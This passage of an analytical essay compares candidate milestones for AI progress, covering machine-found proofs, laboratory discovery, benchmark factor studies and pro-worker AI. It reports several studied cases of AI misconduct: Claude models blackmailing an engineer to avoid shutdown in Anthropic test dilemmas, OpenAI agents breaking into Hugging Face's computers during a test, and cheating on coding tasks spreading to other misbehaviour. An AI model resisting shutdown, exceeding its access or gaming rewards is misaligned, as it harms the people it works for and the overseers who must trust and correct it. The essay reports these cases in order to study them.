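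A solved problem is only a proxy for scientific discovery. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying in March that people prize problems like this partly because solving them should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. A checker can confirm that the 17-million-line proof is valid, but not that it contains such an idea or that anybody can find the idea in it. Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify the argument massively. A lab that counted solved problems would have no reason to wait for them to do so. If it instead counted ideas that other mathematicians went on to use, it would have to wait years for its score.

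A lab also cannot schedule a breakthrough as it might schedule a product. According to Williams, expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year, and Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

Proof checkers can confirm that a proof is correct, but they can't determine who deserves credit for it. In September, 10,000 OpenAI agents working under the company's mathematicians found that the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", as Quanta Magazine reported. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge had been using a particular method on a related one. OpenAI denied the allegation. Checking OpenAI's proof in Lean can't resolve the dispute because it doesn't show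 where the approach came from.

Competition to be first also affects when people publish. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof, Researchers Raced to Beat* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed out their own milestone result because they had heard rumours of the AI proof. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that Anthropic proved VP≠VNP, another famous conjecture in complexity theory, on 23 November, and that OpenAI released its own proof later that day.

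### Laboratory science

Laboratory graders are often more like the fallible grader in the invented example than like Lean. In 2023, researchers at the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Its software identified the products from their X-ray patterns. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Palgrave, Schoop and colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The software had misidentified most of the products, and others were already known. If a lab had used that software to reward a model, it would have trained the model to make known compounds that the software misidentified as new.

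In biology, researchers must also find out what a discovery does. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. In early October nobody yet knew what the new system was for. Only experiments can show what it does and whether it could be as useful as CRISPR.

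In October, CNN reported an objection from University of Copenhagen researchers who had been working on something very similar (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the university, called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that Anthropic had understated how much people had guided the search. Anthropic told The New York Times that it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't read them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*).

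Both accounts could be accurate. Two groups searching the same public databases may well find the same enzymes, and biologists who know where interesting enzymes are likely to be can steer a search without having seen anyone's transcripts. A dated record of the agents' instructions would show how much they were told. For a discovery milestone, that matters as much as whether the enzymes are real, because the same finding could be evidence that AI can do biology by itself or that it can quickly search where biologists point.

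### Tools that predict and agents that act

AI can contribute to science without running any research. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, but researchers choose which protein to study and what to do with the prediction. Google DeepMind presented the second, much stronger version in 2020, and Demis Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold.

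AlphaFold also had an unusually good test. In a regular competition called CASP, contestants predict the shapes of proteins from their sequences. Experimenters have measured these shapes but not yet published them, so nobody can look up the answers. Few other scientific questions come with a test like this. AlphaFold also learned from well over 100,000 structures that people had spent decades measuring, and no similar archive exists for, say, which treatments reverse Alzheimer's disease.

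General agents can attempt such questions because they can read, form a hypothesis, write code and decide what to try next. They can also go wrong in more ways. An AlphaFold prediction can mislead a chemist, but AlphaFold can't break into another company's computers the way OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's during a test.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, wants an AI that is as general as an agent but, like AlphaFold, only answers questions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues set out the plan in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) and call it "Scientist AI". It has two parts. One proposes theories that might explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities:

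P(answer | data) = Σ P(answer | theory) × P(theory | data)

The sum runs over all the theories under consideration. Suppose two theories about a new drug fit the data, one with probability 70% and the other with 30%. Under the first theory, the drug has a 1% chance of causing serious harm, and under the second, 40%. The combined answer is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 40%, or 12.7%. A system that relied only on the likelier theory would answer 1%. Bengio and colleagues also want to use such estimates as a guardrail for other AI systems, blocking any action whose estimated chance of harm exceeds a chosen limit.

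The argument for separating explanation from agency is that explaining something takes only intelligence, while an agent also needs goals and the means to act on them. Training would reward a system built only to explain for assigning accurate probabilities to what the data show, and never for what happens after it answers, so it would have nothing to gain by changing the world or misleading its users. More computing power should bring its answers closer to the correct probabilities, whereas more training on an imperfect reward can make an agent better at exploiting that reward's flaws.

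One objection is that scientists have to choose which experiments to run, and choosing well requires planning. Bengio and colleagues reply that their system could estimate how much each possible experiment would reveal and leave people to run the experiments. That answers the objection in principle, but progress would be limited by how fast people work. A lab with thousands of agents working around the clock would probably get results sooner, which is a serious commercial problem for the proposal even if the design works.

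A user could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking which action is most likely to produce a cure and automatically carrying out the answer. Bengio and colleagues recognise this danger, which no feature of the predictor itself can fully prevent. Predictions can also affect the world, as when a forecast that a bank will fail causes a run on it, so the system might learn to favour self-fulfilling forecasts. The researchers propose to avoid this by having the system predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

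Nobody has shown that the approach works at the scale of the leading models. Language models are trained mostly on what people have claimed, and it is hard to separate the true claims from the false ones outside fields with good tests. Mathematics partly supports Bengio's argument. A finished proof is harmless and anyone can check it, but the labs used agents to find their proofs.

### Truth, autonomy and dangerous knowledge

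Truth is a better training reward than approval. An AI companion can raise its ratings by changing what its user likes, but flattery will not get a false proof past a proof checker like Lean. Training on discoveries should therefore put less pressure on a model to please people, at least where the check is reliable. But it also gives the model little reason to care about people, since it could prove theorems perfectly and still be indifferent to whether anyone gets hurt.

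A lab pursuing discovery also has reason to build more autonomous agents, which can persist, divide up the work and acquire resources, because a hard problem may need weeks of work and a lot of computing power. Williams recalls a thought experiment from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis converts the solar system into computing equipment. The real proof didn't require this, which is a small point in favour of current training, but the thought experiment was about an AI far more powerful than Claude.

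Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of AI safety whom Mowshowitz quotes, worries that the methods behind the proof will make AI good at "anything you can definitely test", including the design of better AI. Williams answers that the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Progress in those two fields alone would still be enough to cause trouble, because the internet's security depends on mathematics.

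In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for "post-quantum" cryptography, which rely on different mathematics.

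The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods. They also promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both will move their systems to the post-quantum standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

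They defended the research by arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that American labs are not the only ones doing it. This is a better reason to test models that may already be able to find such weaknesses than to build models that can. But a lab could hardly train a model to excel at number theory without also giving it some ability to break codes based on it.

Secrecy made the danger hard for outsiders to judge. On 2 December three federal agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency, in a notice it issued alone, called the discoveries "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) describe the later statements as a coordinated effort to calm fears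 after the conflicting warnings rattled markets. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, did say that the discovery was new and valid, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...*.

Scientists normally get credit for a discovery by publishing it, but in this case the responsible choice was to withhold the details. If the milestone had counted published results, the two companies would have received no credit for holding back, and each would have had to worry that the other would publish first.

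## Whether a different milestone would produce a different system

A lab that built a separate AI for each of the goals described so far would probably end up with five quite different systems. The goals differ in how the lab would know that it had succeeded and in what it would reward along the way:

| Goal | Who or what judges success | How fast feedback comes | How easily an AI can fake success | Autonomy rewarded | Whose abilities grow |
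|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | Professionals, clients or a program | Minutes to days | Fairly easily, with polish or by exploiting the grader | High | The AI's |
| Research automation | The lab itself, often with an AI grader | Hours for a task, months for a better model | Easily where no reliable score exists | Very high | The AI's and its successors' |
| Companionship | The user | Seconds for a rating, months for wellbeing | Very easily, by changing what the user likes | Low | Mostly the AI's, unless the lab measures the user's |
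| Tutoring | An exam taken without the AI | Weeks or months | With difficulty, if the exam is supervised and the questions are new | Low | The student's |
| Discovery | A proof checker, an experiment or a clinical trial | Days to many years | With great difficulty in mathematics, more easily in a laboratory | High | The AI's, and scientists' if they can follow the result |

But the leading labs sell general models. People use the same ChatGPT subscription to draft contracts, talk about their troubles and get hints in Study Mode. A sceptic could therefore argue that the milestone hardly matters. If training on any hard task makes a model better at everything, a lab aiming at office work and a lab aiming at curing diseases will build nearly the same model, and a new definition of AGI would change only what the labs announce.

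Whether the sceptic is right depends on how far training affects a model beyond the tasks it was trained on. The evidence on this differs between a model's abilities and its conduct.

### Scores that rise together

Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index that reduces a model's results on dozens of benchmarks to one number. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability. The expected score is then

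1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet should score 50% and GPT-5 should score 88%.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single index predicts a model's benchmark scores well. It would predict them poorly if the model's abilities were unrelated to one another. Epoch AI also looked for the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. That sum captured about half of the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it.

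Studies with fewer benchmarks found an even stronger common factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explains 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. In human intelligence tests, one factor typically explains 40% to 60%.

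The most relevant study for a labour-centric milestone is *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), which examines whether tests of paid work measure anything that other tests don't. Zhu took 96 model configurations with scores on twelve benchmarks. Four, including GDPval, imitate professional work or require a model to use tools over many steps. Zhu hid each of these four in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. A summary with three numbers per model raised this to 81%, though its advantage disappeared with some statistical methods. Under a rule Zhu set in advance, the work benchmarks did not form a separate group.

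This is good evidence for the sceptic, but Zhu never hid all four work benchmarks at once. Part of the success may come from predicting one work benchmark from another, so the study can't show how well academic tests alone would predict work benchmark results.

### One ability or a large budget

Scores in different subjects can rise together even if learning one subject doesn't help with another. Suppose a lab buys training data for law and for chemistry, and over three years its models score 20, 50 and 80 in law and 10, 40 and 70 in chemistry. The scores are perfectly correlated, although nothing the models learned about law helped them with chemistry. If the lab then stopped buying chemistry data, its next model might score 90 in law and still only 70 in chemistry.

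Time alone therefore produces some of the common factor. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a typical rank correlation of 0.73, and warned that benchmarks covering many years will correlate more strongly, because a model from 2019 scores lower than one from 2025 on almost anything. Two of the studies tried to remove this effect by comparing each model's scores with what its release date would predict. Krakauer's common factor fell from 90% to 77% of the variation. Zhu's fell from about 75% to 60% of the variation the benchmarks share, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true change could be zero.

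A strong common factor remains in both, but wealth could explain that too, because a rich lab can buy more training data for every subject than a poor one can in the same month.

Epoch AI describes the two possibilities as a "deep" world and a "contingent" one. In a deep world, a single underlying ability governs performance on all sorts of tasks, so developers can only raise that ability. In a contingent world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and the scores rise together because customers want all of them. The choice of milestone could matter a great deal in a contingent world, where someone has to decide which abilities to fund, but it would hardly matter in a deep one.

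Epoch AI found a hint that a different milestone would produce a different system. After the main factor, the next-largest pattern in the variation combined strength at acting on a computer with weakness at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that fitted this pattern best were all Claude models, and the five that fitted it worst were all OpenAI's, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness". It matched what people understood Anthropic's priorities to be. The pattern was only borderline significant, and the models are now old, but the same contrast appeared again in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics and a Claude model led on software.

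Krakauer found that the common factor weakened as labs began to train models to reason at length. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models from the year to March 2024, 80% among those from the following six months, and 64% among later ones. The last group contains four models, far too few to establish a trend, and Krakauer calls the results provisional.

The labs' spending is stronger evidence. They pay former bankers, lawyers and engineers to write training tasks for particular industries, which they would have little reason to do if training on mathematics also taught a model banking. Epoch AI adds that training on these specialised tasks might still improve a model in other fields, and labs have published little that would settle the question.

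Together, these studies suggest that a different milestone would change a model's abilities only moderately, and its main effect would be on the order in which the model acquires them. The order can still matter, because a model that becomes an expert at hacking a year before it becomes an expert at securing software is more dangerous than one that learns them in the reverse order.

All the benchmarks in these studies also test an AI on tasks it does by itself, so none measures whether a student remembers a lesson or whether a lonely user starts seeing friends again. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low score on its index despite being very capable in its own field, so adopting the index as a milestone would give a lab no reason to build a system like AlphaFold.

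### Whether good conduct spreads

The five goals differ more in the behavior they reward than in the knowledge they require. A tutor and an office assistant both need to know how to solve an equation, but only the tutor should sometimes withhold the solution.

A lab can change some of a model's behaviour without training a new one. In the Turkish mathematics trial, the plain chatbot and the guarded tutor were both GPT-4 with different instructions. This partly supports the sceptic, since one general model served both purposes. But someone had to care about exam results before writing the tutor's instructions.

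It is less clear what happens to conduct that nobody wrote instructions for. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this at Anthropic with tests that put models in fictional dilemmas. In one, some Claude models from 2025 had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Others gave models a chance to sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. The paper attributes the misbehavior largely to a difference between training and testing: nearly all of the models' safety training was chat, while in the tests they acted through tools such as email. In unfamiliar settings, the models seemed to fall back on what they had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

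Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which it behaved well reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

The most efficient training material, chats in which Claude gave thoughtful advice to a user facing a dilemma, was quite unlike the test. With 3 million tokens of these chats, the model did as well as it had with about 85 million tokens of explained dilemmas, and it did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained directly on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

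In another experiment that also used no examples of the test, researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why) and on stories about AIs behaving well. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, gave a gloomier assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they look, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that simply showing a model good behaviour generalized poorly, and they got their best results only after trying many versions of the training data.

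If the right kind of ethical training carries over to other situations, a lab could spend nearly all its effort training a model on work tasks such as code and spreadsheets, and still give it a decent character by adding a small amount of very good material about values. The milestone would then have little influence on how the model behaves.

If alignment training usually carries over poorly to new settings, a model will behave well mainly in the settings the lab thought to include, and the milestone will influence which settings those are. A model trained to balance accounts might be scrupulous about a client's money but have no consistent way of responding to a teenager who tells it that nobody else understands them.

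*Teaching Claude Why* doesn't show which of these would happen under heavy training on work tasks. Its improvements survived a further round of reinforcement learning, but the tasks in that round targeted harmlessness. The researchers also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where training rewards cheating. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, cheating on coding tasks spread to other misbehaviour. For now, it seems safer to assume that the choice of tasks will affect a model's conduct, probably more than it affects the model's abilities.

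### The Turing Trap

Several researchers want to change the target. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, objects to comparing AI with people, a habit he traces to Turing's imitation game. An AI that does what a worker already does gives the employer a substitute, so the worker loses bargaining power. The AI's owners could share their gains, but everyone else would depend on their willingness to keep sharing. The trap is that people who have lost their economic power also lack the political power to get it back.

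Brynjolfsson prefers AI that augments people, letting them do things they couldn't do before. People then remain necessary and can insist on a share of what they help to produce. He also expects augmentation to create more wealth. If the ancient Greeks had automated all their jobs, such as herding sheep, making pots and bleeding the sick, they would have had plenty of leisure and pots, but their health and living standards would still have been far below ours, because most of the value created since then came from new goods and services.

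A lab could follow this advice by dropping the phrase "outperform humans" from its definition of AGI, but Brynjolfsson thinks managers and legislators would need to change too. Imitating a human skill appeals to researchers because they know the task is possible, and to managers because they can swap a machine into one task and measure the saving. American legislators encourage imitation by taxing labour more heavily than equipment.

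The main difficulty is that augmentation can turn into replacement without any change in the AI. The number of workers an industry needs is

total demand/output per worker

Suppose AI doubles what each lawyer can do. If cheaper legal advice makes demand two and a half times as large, the industry needs 25% more lawyers, but if demand grows by only half, it needs 25% fewer. Brynjolfsson gives the example of jet engines, which made pilots far more productive but still increased their number because demand for flights grew even more. A lab can't tell from the tool alone whether it will lead to more jobs or fewer.

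Augmentation also produces data for training AI to replace people. When a person corrects an AI's draft, a lab can use the correction to train the next model, as Google could with the hundreds of messages that teachers rewrote for LearnLM. Once the drafts no longer need correction, the employer has less reason to keep the person who corrected them.

Brynjolfsson also co-wrote, with Hendrycks and many others, the ten-domain definition of AGI, which compares AI with a well-educated adult. Researchers can measure how human-like AI has become without wanting it to be human-like. But if he is right that people are drawn to building AI that imitates humans, a prominent score of this kind could easily become a target.

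### Pro-worker AI

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, make a similar case with more attention to policy. A short summary, *Building pro-worker AI*, defines pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable". Such AI might help people take on new tasks or learn new skills, as well as help with their existing tasks. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the market may supply too little of it, because firms and developers have the wrong incentives, past choices are hard to reverse, and a pro-automation ideology pervades the industry. This last reason is close to a claim that labour-centric milestones steer labs.

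They consider nine policy directions, so most of the burden would fall on governments. The directions include investment in AI for health care and education, changes to the tax code, antitrust enforcement and intellectual property protection for workers' expertise. Labs now pay professionals to write training tasks, but the intellectual property protection might also require them to pay people whose ordinary work they used for training.

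The economist Joshua Gans also wants technology that improves welfare and makes incomes more equal, but he objects that the proposal never clearly defines pro-worker AI. For example, an AI that lets nurses diagnose common illnesses makes nurses' skills more valuable and doctors' skills less valuable. Someone would have to decide which group counts, and a lab could probably find some group of workers that benefits from almost any product.

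AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) builds on Gans's critique, arguing that technology affects jobs through millions of business decisions, which no government plan can neatly direct. This is a good reason to doubt precise forecasts of a policy's effects, but a weaker reason to do nothing, since a tax code that favours equipment over labour already influences those decisions.

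One advantage of a labour-centric milestone over all these alternatives is that it measures something with large effects on society. A government planning for unemployment or retraining needs to know which jobs AI can do, and it would learn more about that from GDPval than from a companion's effect on loneliness. If labs aimed at something else, outside organisations could still measure which jobs AI can do, and their measurements would probably be more reliable because labs would have less reason to train for them.

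### Testing people and AI together

*Position*, a machine-learning conference paper by Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), calls for more "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI do a task together and receive one score. Researchers could make this change without waiting for legislators. The test designer specifies who takes part, what the person and the AI can each see and do, and how to score the result. Haupt argues that if developers measure only how well models do human tasks, they will improve models at those tasks instead of at working with people.

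In Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, the joint performance Y depends on a budget of computation K and on the minutes of human time L:

Y = f(K, L)

A tester would report what the person achieves alone, f(0, L), what the AI achieves alone, f(K, 0), and what they achieve together. Suppose three models help somebody prepare a legal brief in 30 minutes, with these invented scores:

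| Model | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 70 | 85 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 82 |
| C | 60 | 95 | 95 |

An ordinary benchmark would rank B above A, but a person who wants help should choose A. A lab that competed on joint scores would therefore have a reason to make its model explain its work and ask useful questions, even though neither helps when the model works alone.

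Model C shows the weakness of the method. It has the best joint score and the largest improvement over the person's own result, 35 points, although the person contributes nothing. A lab that optimized for either measure would do best by building a full replacement for the person. The tester could instead reward the person's contribution, which is 15 points with A and none with C, but then a lab could raise its score by making the AI worse on its own. Joint tests favour augmentation only while people still add something, and an employer could also use them to see exactly when people no longer do.

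The practical obstacles to joint tests are cost and time. A program can run an ordinary benchmark overnight, but a joint test needs people, whose performance varies and improves with practice. Nobody has yet built simulated users that testers trust. The Stanford lab lists its centaur evaluations as still in preparation, but a few existing studies come close. One is Eedi's trial of LearnLM with human supervisors, but it had no group taught by LearnLM alone, so it couldn't show how much the supervisors added.

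### Tools without the full combination

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, would rule out the usual milestone. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. A system with only one or two of these can be useful and manageable. AlphaFold is very good at its task but narrow and passive, and a self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. A system with all three could replace people in nearly any role and would be much harder to control.

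OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by this same combination. "Highly autonomous" covers autonomy, "most economically valuable work" covers generality, and "outperform humans" covers intelligence. Aguirre thinks people should agree not to build a system that meets this definition. A lab that accepted his view would try to build powerful tools that each lack at least one of the three properties. It could still build tools for tutoring and much of science, but not an automated AI researcher that chooses its own work.

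Aguirre doesn't expect labs to stop on their own. He proposes legal limits on the computing power used to train and run AI, along with strict liability for developers who combine the three properties. The governments of the countries with the most advanced chips and labs would have to adopt these rules more or less together.

It may be too late for a rule that prevents the combination. Astra is already general, and it worked for hours without guidance to break through a browser's defences. Governments would have to withdraw or restrict products that companies now depend on, which is much harder than forbidding something nobody has built. Autonomy is also easy to add from outside, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledged of their own non-agentic design. A limit on computing power would be easier to enforce than a ban on autonomy, but, like the thresholds in existing laws, it would measure danger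 only roughly.

### Several scores in place of one

Another possibility is to keep measuring AI broadly but drop the single milestone. A lab or an outside tester would publish a separate score for each faculty, as Burnell and colleagues propose for their list of ten.

How useful this is depends on whether the scores are really separate. Krakauer suggests talking about the "dimension of intelligence" instead of AGI, and estimates it with the formula

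(Σλ)²/Σλ²

where each λ is the amount of variation that one independent pattern in the scores explains. If five benchmarks all move together, the result is 1. If they are unrelated and vary equally, it is 5. For models from the year to March 2024 Krakauer got 1.19, and for those from the next six months 1.62. The samples are again tiny, but both results are much closer to one dimension than to five.

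A reader might therefore learn little more from ten scores for cognitive ability than from two or three. Zhu proposes a way to check whether a new benchmark deserves its own column. The tester first removes the effect of release dates and checks whether the benchmark separates from the common factor, then tests how well the other benchmarks predict it. The columns most likely to add information are probably those missing from today's leaderboards, such as how much students learn and how users are doing months later.

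However, people tend to turn profiles back into single numbers, as Hendrycks and colleagues did by adding up the scores for their ten domains. Suppose a lab's model scores 95 for work, 60 for learning gain and 40 for users' wellbeing, an average of 65. If the lab aims to raise the average, it will improve whichever score is easiest to improve, which is probably work, where feedback comes fastest. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' proposal for many specific goals has the same weakness.

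A lab could avoid this by setting a minimum for every score. If each had to reach 70, raising the work score beyond that would bring the lab no closer to its milestone, so it would have to improve learning and wellbeing. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already works a little like this, since a Critical rating for one danger brings stricter rules even if the other ratings are low. But a lab with such minimums for its main goal would have to wait months for each wellbeing result, while its competitors announced new records on work tasks every few weeks. It would need investors willing to wait, or a regulator that held its competitors to the same minimums.
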